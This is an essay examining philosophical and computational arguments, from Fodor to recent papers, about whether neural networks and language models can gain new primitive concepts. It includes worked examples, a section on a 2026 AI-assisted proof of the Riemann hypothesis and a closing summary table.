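Philosophers and psychologists argued over whether anyone can learn a new basic concept long before researchers could inspect a language model's activations. Several recent claims about language models repeat those arguments, often without specifying what is assumed to be fixed. By definition, a network with frozen weights can't gain a new detector, because its weights and nonlinearities are its detectors, but this has no bearing on what training can do. The interesting arguments still apply when the weights change, or rule out something frozen weights seem to allow, such as a new use of old features.

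### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that learning never produces a new primitive concept. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, distinguish three versions of his argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008. The common core is:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about it and test them against evidence.
2. A learner can build hypotheses only from concepts it already has.
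3. A primitive concept can't be built from other concepts.
4. So any hypothesis about a primitive concept must already contain that concept, and testing the hypothesis can't be how the learner acquires it.

For example, psychologists might ask people to work out from labelled pictures what a "dax" is. If a dax is anything small or red, people can find the answer by combining "small", "red" and "or". They gain a belief about which combination the word stands for, but they could already have thought of the combination. Bayesian learning has the same limit. Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis H the probability

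P(H | data) = P(data | H) P(H) / P(data),

so a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the data are. Rule and Piantadosi point out that neural networks are no exception, since the architecture determines in advance every function that any setting of the weights could produce.

In 1975 Fodor concluded only that learning can't increase what a mind can express, just as writing a program in Python can't increase what Python can express. In 1981 he added that hardly any everyday words have definitions. Most concepts, including "carburetor", would then be primitive and therefore innate, although experience might trigger them. By 2008 he held that people can't learn complex concepts either, because someone who tests whether a word means "green or triangular" is already using that concept.

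The argument treats the architecture as fixed, but a function the architecture can compute can still be new to the network, and the network doesn't have to represent it as a hypothesis before computing it. Suppose a unit starts as ReLU(a + b − 0.5), where a and b again stand for red and triangle. It gives 0.5 when only one property is present and 1.5 when both are. We want it to give 1 for red triangles and 0 for everything else, so we take one step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors over the four possible inputs.

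The unit's output is 0.5 too high for each of the three inputs that activate it. Each weight affects two of these outputs, so its errors sum to 1, and the bias affects all three, so its errors sum to 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the step lowers each weight by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the bias by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The unit becomes ReLU(0.8a + 0.8b − 0.8), which gives 0.8 for red triangles and 0 for everything else. Before the step, it responded to either property alone. The calculation used the inputs, the errors and the current weights, and the network never had to represent "red triangle" in order to test it.

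Whoever labelled the examples here already had the concept, and one could object on that ground. The objection doesn't apply to the pretraining of a language model, where the only target is the next word. Nobody labelled the plural nouns for Pythia-1B, yet a latent for them became important during training.

Fodor could also deny that this is learning. He accepted that people might acquire concepts in other ways, such as through brain surgery or a blow to the head, and he reserved "learning" for cases where the evidence supports the content of what is learned. Gradient descent is much closer to learning than to these, because the data determine what the unit comes to detect. If the labels had been for "red or triangle", the same step would have raised the bias to −0.4 and left the weights unchanged, making the unit more responsive to each property by itself.

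Whether this counts as learning also makes little difference to the question about networks. Fodor's own 2008 account allows people to acquire primitives without learning them. A person first learns a stereotype by induction, and then a brain process that Fodor thought was not rational "locks" the new concept onto a property in the world. If a network can do the equivalent, it can grow primitives without learning them.

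### Are distributed representations only rearrangements?

Fodor replied separately to people who thought his argument did not apply to neural networks. Networks often use distributed representations, in which many units together represent one thing. He argued that calling representations distributed is either a claim about how brains implement concepts, which does not affect his argument, or a claim that some representations are built out of others. The second claim is just the old programme of defining complex concepts in terms of simple ones.

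The unit that detects red triangles fits Fodor's description fairly well. Its inputs already represent red and triangle, and what it represents follows from what they represent. The detector is new, but a follower of Fodor would call it a new complex concept rather than a new primitive.

In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* (2016), Nicholas Shea argues that a network can develop a new representation through a process that we explain by its weights, activity and learning rule, without mentioning what anything inside the network means. This contradicts the debate's assumption that if a representation isn't innate, we must be able to explain its development by what earlier representations meant. Existing representations may also help to activate a new one without being parts of it.

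For example, a hidden unit might start with random weights on the pixels of an image, so that it responds to some images more than others but to nothing in particular. Over many updates, it could then become a curve detector because certain pixels tended to be bright together when the network made certain errors. No earlier unit represented parts of a curve for it to combine.

If the curve detector could not be new because it is a function of pixels, no visual feature could ever be new. Hummel and Kellman called that standard absurd. Shea's reply is strongest for early training and early layers, where most of a unit's inputs have no settled meaning. Late in training, many upstream units do represent something, and a new detector may well combine their contents as Fodor described. Fodor's claim that networks can only rebuild old representations is therefore too general, but it is probably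 right about some features that form during fine-tuning.

### How could someone acquire a primitive?

Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis used Fodor's own theory of meaning to argue against him. According to that theory, the concept "dog" represents dogs because dogs, or signs of dogs, reliably activate it, not because it has a definition. To acquire "dog", a child therefore needs to establish the right causal connection, but doesn't need a hypothesis about what dogs are. As Rule and Piantadosi summarise the proposal, children tend to group things by shape and to assume that animals of one kind share some hidden essence. A child who meets a dog and finds its shape unfamiliar may create a new mental symbol for it, and these two tendencies then help to connect the symbol to dogs in general.

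Laurence and Margolis presented this as a sketch of a strategy, and it covers only natural kinds such as animals, but it applies easily to networks. If meaning depends on causal connections, a unit that training has made sensitive to dogs has acquired the relevant connection. The theory also lets us test this by checking whether the unit responds to new dogs and stays inactive for foxes.

The psychologist Susan Carey gave two examples of learners that seem to acquire new primitives. Indigo buntings, which are migratory birds, learn from the night sky how to navigate, and those raised in a planetarium with a false star map can be disoriented for life. They may not gain a new concept, though, since they might have an innate concept of a north star and learn only where the star is. Her other example is children learning to count. They first memorise the number words as a list with little meaning.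 They then notice that moving along the list parallels adding an object to a small set, and extend this parallel to numbers too large for any system they were born with.

Georges Rey replied that children could already express the number concepts in principle and only needed to start using them. In his terms, the children Carey describes increase their "functioning psychological expressive power", while their "semantic expressive power" stays the same. Rule and Piantadosi think Rey's understanding of innateness is empty.

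Rey's distinction applies clearly to a network. Semantic power corresponds to the set of functions the architecture can compute, and functioning power corresponds to the function its current weights compute. Training at a fixed width changes only functioning power. But if semantic power is enough for having a feature, nearly everything is innate. An untrained transformer already "has" every feature that any training run could give it, including features that contradict each other and features of languages that nobody speaks. Someone who asks whether a network can acquire a new primitive usually wants to know what it can do after training that it couldn't do before, which is a question about functioning power.

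### Chunking and limited resources

Rule and Piantadosi begin their reply by arguing that people don't increase their expressive power when they acquire concepts. Some simple systems of rules are Turing-universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If human minds are also universal and concepts are computations, a mind with unlimited time and memory could already express every possible concept, so acquiring one could not increase its expressive power.

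But real minds have limits, and chunking lets them express thoughts they otherwise couldn't. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time. Without chunking, it can't express a thought that requires six primitives. If it combines three primitives and names the result, then does the same with the other three, it can express the thought by joining the two names. If each chunk can contain five symbols, a thought can cover up to 25 primitives with one level of naming and 125 with two.

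Fodor accepted that memory limits matter in practice but considered them theoretically uninteresting. They are hard to ignore in a network, which has to fit its features into a fixed activation space and its computation into a fixed number of layers. The part of Rule and Piantadosi's argument that relies on universality doesn't apply to a single pass through the network, because the pass can't run longer on a harder problem.

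Chunks save steps and reduce interference. If early layers retrieve "northeastern" as one item, later layers don't have to join its pieces. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, fifty active attributes typically disturb another feature's reading by √50/64, or about 0.11, while one item with its own direction disturbs it by about 1/64, or 0.016. A network that stores "elephant" separately can therefore represent an elephant alongside many more features, as long as it doesn't need all fifty attributes at the same time.

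Chunking adds a compositional unit. By the definition Rule and Piantadosi use for concepts, "elephant" isn't a primitive if the mind defines it by its attributes. But they note that researchers who build systems with growing libraries of functions often call any named item a primitive. A network with a fixed activation space can clearly gain primitives in this second sense during training.

A network with frozen weights may also be able to chunk. Rule and Piantadosi introduce readers to fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which people vault over canals with a pole. A language model that reads this definition in a prompt can use the word for the rest of the conversation. It is less clear whether the model handles the definition as a single item or looks it up again each time it uses the word. Either way, the model can no longer use the word once the prompt is gone, unless some other system stores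 it.

Alan Turing noticed a similar puzzle in 1950. Learning seems to change a machine's rules, yet the rules that describe how it reacts to every possible history never change. He answered that learning changes more limited rules, which hold only for a time. In a neural network, the architecture and the training algorithm are the permanent rules, and the weights are the temporary ones.

### Marcus's simulations

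The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more specific case in *Can connectionism save constructivism?* (1998). Jeffrey Elman and colleagues had argued in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) that neural networks can develop new kinds of representation without having innate ones. Marcus simulated networks of the kind they had relied on, including one that predicts the next word in a sentence, and found that the networks could not extend what they had learned to items left out of training. He concluded that they had not developed abstract representations, such as one that applies to any word, and that when a network did seem to have one, its designers had built it in.

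The reason is easy to see in a network that learns to copy four on-off inputs to four outputs. In each training step, the weight from input j to output i changes by

−η eᵢ xⱼ,

where η is the learning rate, eᵢ measures the error at output i and xⱼ is the value of input j. Suppose input 4 is always off during training. Then x₄ is always 0, and the weights leading from input 4 never change. Output 4, meanwhile, learns only to stay off. If input 4 is switched on after training, nothing the network has learned tells output 4 to follow it. A person who had copied the first three inputs a few hundred times would probably guess that the fourth works the same way.

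This derivation is correct for any network width and any length of training, provided each item has its own input unit. If a new item instead activates a mixture of familiar units, the trained weights apply to it and the network may generalise. Marcus could answer that the designers' choice of input units then supplies the abstraction.

That answer works less well for the middle of a deep network. In a language model, word vectors usually start at random values, and training gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. Later layers can then process a rare noun like a common one because of a similarity that no designer specified. A narrow form of the problem remains, since a token that never appears in training has a vector with no useful meaning.

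Transformers also show that Marcus was partly right about the importance of design. An attention head can carry information from one position to another whatever its content, which makes copying an unfamiliar sequence much easier than it was for the networks of the 1990s. Training still has to set the weights that use this ability, but the architecture makes the abstract operation available. Marcus's results are therefore strong evidence against one kind of network and one way of coding inputs. They don't establish that training can never produce an abstract detector, and it is hard to say how much is already built into a modern architecture.

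### Does a language model stay on its learned manifold?

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has made one of the best-known recent arguments of this type. Misra (2025), in *Language models*, asks us to imagine a language model trained on the physics of the years before 1915 and given unlimited computing power. He predicts that it would refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results creatively, but would never derive Einstein's relativity. To do that it would have to reject absolute time, which he says requires "creating a new conceptual structure, not navigating within an existing one". bigdegenenergy's *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with Misra, gives a geometric version of the claim, in which new science requires leaving the manifold that the model has learned. Laid out as premises, the argument is:

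1. Training gives a model a manifold, a curved surface of possible internal states.
2. Running the model moves it from one point on this manifold to another.
3. A new conceptual structure such as relativity isn't on the manifold.
4. So the model can't reach it, however long it runs.

These premises are about frozen weights, and their force depends on what the manifold contains. If it contains every state that the frozen model could produce, the model stays on it by definition. The argument then depends entirely on the claim that no such state corresponds to relativity, which needs its own evidence. A language model gives every token a probability proportional to e^z, where z is the token's score, and e^z is never exactly zero. The model could therefore write any possible text, including Einstein's papers.

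A possible text may be far too unlikely to matter. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 1/100, the whole text has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and no feasible amount of blind sampling would find it. But this limit depends on how the system searches, so it isn't absolute. A system that checks its intermediate steps and builds on the good ones only needs each step to be reasonably likely, which is much easier than producing the whole text at once.

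Suppose instead that the manifold is just the region that activations occupied during training. A frozen model can produce activations outside that region, as the example network does when it receives its first red triangle. Whether a sequence of such departures could lead to a new theory is an open question.

Misra bases his confidence on measurements showing that transformers come within 0.1 bits of the exact Bayesian answer in controlled tasks. In one of these tasks, a model has to infer a random matching between ten symbols and ten others from examples, so there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, hypotheses, all fixed in advance by the task's design. If a model only ever did Bayesian inference over a fixed list like this one, it could never add a hypothesis, and Fodor's argument would apply. But doing well on this task doesn't show that the model has a fixed list for everything else.

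The manifolds that Misra and his colleagues measured reflect a model's uncertainty, so they don't show which concepts it can form either. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) studied the vectors that attention heads pass on in the last layer of several language models. When all the prompts came from one subject, these vectors varied mostly along a line or a plane, and their position along the main axis correlated strongly with how uncertain the model was about the next word. Removing this axis from Pythia-410M changed the geometry but didn't worsen the model's Bayesian-like behaviour to a matching degree. The paper concluded that the model's uncertainty can be read from the axis, but that the computation doesn't run through it alone.

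If the weights can change, the argument also needs the premise that training can't alter the manifold in the necessary way. Misra's thought experiment doesn't specify whether the unlimited computing power could be used for more training, for example on the model's own successful derivations. Training created the manifold, and it does alter the set of states a model can produce.

### Could a model invent general relativity?

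Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, also uses Einstein as the test case but has a different account of what is missing. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates deduction (deriving consequences from rules), induction (finding patterns in many examples) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He accepts that language models are good at the first two. A model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It couldn't have come up with those assumptions, however, for two reasons:

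- The data gave it nothing to correct. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and astronomers explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by an undiscovered planet. A system that only reduces prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce.
- Einstein reached the idea that acceleration mimics gravity by imagining what a falling observer would feel. A language model has read about falling but has no physical experience to simulate.

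The history is persuasive evidence that not all discovery is data compression, but it is weaker evidence about what networks can represent. A missing error signal is a problem with the training objective, which could be changed. Zahavy himself says that a model could plausibly notice the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time, and such a contradiction is also a kind of error. He argues that finding the contradiction is much easier than choosing the axioms that resolve it. That is fair, but it shows only that the jump is a hard search problem, not that it is structurally impossible.

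Zahavy's proposed remedy also limits the conclusion. He suggests training models in simulated worlds where they can intervene and observe the results. Such a model would still be a neural network, and the proposal does not require its layers to widen during training. He also says the proposal is meant for the physical sciences, since mathematicians work with abstract structures instead of bodily experience.

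### Who decides to add a primitive?

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that current systems search within a vocabulary of concepts and rarely decide on their own to extend it. They call this the vocabulary gap. Unlike most writers on the subject, they define what a new primitive would have to achieve. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within its search budget, and let L′(f) be the length after the system adds a primitive π to its language. If the system finds no solution, the length is infinite. The primitive is "generative" for a family of tasks if it meets two conditions:

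- **Compression:** the length of π's own definition plus the sum of all the L′(f) is less than the sum of all the L(f).
- **Feasibility:** some tasks had no solution within the budget before and have one now.

The idea is close to chunking, but it usefully adds that a primitive must save more length across many tasks than its own definition adds. The formula fails, though, when some task had no solution before. That task's length was infinite, so the old total was too, and any finite new total is smaller. Even an absurdly long definition then passes the compression test. Comparing lengths only on tasks that were solvable both before and after would fix this.

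Cao and Yang imagine a model that has never been trained on mathematics and sees scenes with five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would create the concept of number and add it to its vocabulary for later use, and answer that no current system does this. They describe no experiment, and their answer depends heavily on the word "autonomous". They accept that models form concepts during training but count these as inherited from the data. Children also get much of their concept of number from their surroundings, so the difference must be in who starts the process and who keeps the result.

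The claim is partly trivial when weights are frozen, since nothing a model does in one conversation changes its detectors. But a model can be part of a larger system with a memory. Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, a program that solves tasks, turns recurring code fragments into named functions, and uses those functions in later tasks. They regard it as a limited exception because people supply the tasks and the standard of success. DreamCoder still shows that a system can extend its own vocabulary and store the new items in a library outside any network's weights.

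Another argument points to a verifier gap. A system that invents a concept has to decide whether to keep it, and the tasks that would show its value may not exist yet. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it limits which primitives a system keeps, not which ones a network can form.

### Growth from unexplained experience

Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, gives a mathematical account of when a learner should add a concept. The learner's concepts span a subspace C of a larger space. Each experience u has a residual, the part of u that is perpendicular to C and that the current concepts can't express. The learner tries to minimise

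L(C) = Σ |residual of u|² + λ dim(C),

where λ is the price of each dimension. Adding a unit vector v perpendicular to C reduces the first term by the sum of (residual · v)² over all experiences and raises the second by λ. So the learner should add v only if that sum is greater than λ.

For example, let C be the horizontal axis of a plane, and let the experiences be (3, 4) and (1, 2). The residuals are (0, 4) and (0, 2). Adding the vertical axis removes 16 + 4 = 20 units of error, which is worthwhile if λ is below 20. A direction perpendicular to every residual removes no error but still incurs the penalty λ, so the learner never adds it. Amornbunchornvej concludes that imagination can't introduce arbitrary novelty. Imagination helps only by producing new residuals or by strengthening existing ones until they exceed the threshold.

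Oddly, the second route lets a learner accept a new concept without new information. If C is the first axis, one experience of (1, 2, 0) leaves a squared residual of 4, which isn't enough to justify a new concept when λ is 10. But if the learner imagines the same experience twice more, the total rises to 12 and the learner accepts the concept.

The account describes how the used subspace grows within a larger, fixed space. In network terms, the learner gains a new direction but no new activation dimension. The model also takes the vectors u as given, so it doesn't explain where new detectors come from. If a layer has h = (a, b, 0) and C is the plane of the first two coordinates, every residual is zero, so the learner will never add AND, even if its task is to compute XOR and it fails half the time. Cascade-correlation would add it, because that algorithm responds to errors on the task instead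 of errors in describing the input. The limit on novelty therefore comes from the chosen criterion and doesn't apply to learning in general. Amornbunchornvej doesn't claim that language models follow this criterion.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

While these arguments were appearing, AI systems began to solve famous problems in mathematics. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, jointly certified that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the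 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) includes their statement.

This is decisive evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already written, but its implications for new concepts are less clear. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao had said a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. A new connection could come from combining old features in a new way, which Misra expressly allows, while a new type of mathematics would be closer to a new primitive.

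Early accounts of the proof suggest that it makes at least one new connection. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, which links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very high powers but are too small for this to be possible. Within five days, a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, had also cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the main argument on 2 December.

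Mathematicians have not settled how new the ideas are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things people had already "toyed with". He says the new proof seems to have completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory and how much uses existing techniques.

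Claude's ideas are also hard to separate from Alpöge's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge had been combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them already new, and says he guided the work to the right analogous situation before Claude moved ahead of him. One of Claude's suggestions was to apply a chain of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one kind of symmetric function into another, with the chain's length growing with the square root of the range of numbers under study. Such a chain combines old parts, but it may also be a unit in its own right, with uses beyond this proof. The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and a group called Axiom Math has extended it to further zeta functions, using three cited theorems as axioms. Cao and Yang ask for this kind of reuse in a new primitive.

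Still, the proof is consistent with several of the sceptical arguments as worded. Cao and Yang count theorem proving with a checker as work within a fixed frame, and Zahavy already expected models to do well at deriving results from given axioms. They would have to explain how a system limited in this way found a route that generations of mathematicians had missed, but none of them said that it couldn't.

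The proof does not help us choose between the four readings of "new feature primitive". Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. If its weights were frozen throughout, the model gained no detectors, and any new unit was in the prompts, notes and Lean files that it wrote and reused. Earlier training on mathematics may have created the detectors that made the work possible, or it may have made better use of existing detectors, as lazy training does. The checkers examined the text of the proof, which could be correct under any of these histories. To find out which one is true, someone would have to compare the model's activations at different stages of training and test which of its features the key steps depended on.

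### The arguments by reading

The table gives a verdict on each argument's conclusion that a network can't gain the item in question. "Trivial" means the conclusion follows from the definitions or from what the argument holds fixed. The constructivist argument appears for comparison. The manifold argument has two rows because its verdict changes when training continues. The one "true" verdict applies only to learners that follow the basis-extension criterion.

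| Argument | What is fixed | New direction | New detector | New activation dimension | New compositional unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor: learners only test hypotheses built from concepts they have | Architecture | False | False | Trivial | False |
| Fodor: distributed representations only rebuild old ones | Architecture | Trivial | False | Trivial | Trivial |
| Constructivists: a network must grow to escape its hypothesis space | Architecture | False | False | Trivial | False |
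| Marcus: networks derive no abstraction that their design didn't presuppose | Architecture and input coding | False | Open | Trivial | Open |
| Learned manifold, without further training | Weights | Open | Trivial | Trivial | Open |
| Learned manifold, with further training | Architecture | False | False | Trivial | False |
| Abductive jump: language models can't invent new axioms | Current training methods | Open | Open | Trivial | Open |
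| Vocabulary gap: no system extends its own concepts | Weights | Open | Trivial | Trivial | Open |
| Basis extension: concepts grow only along residuals | The space that contains all experiences | True | False | Trivial | False |
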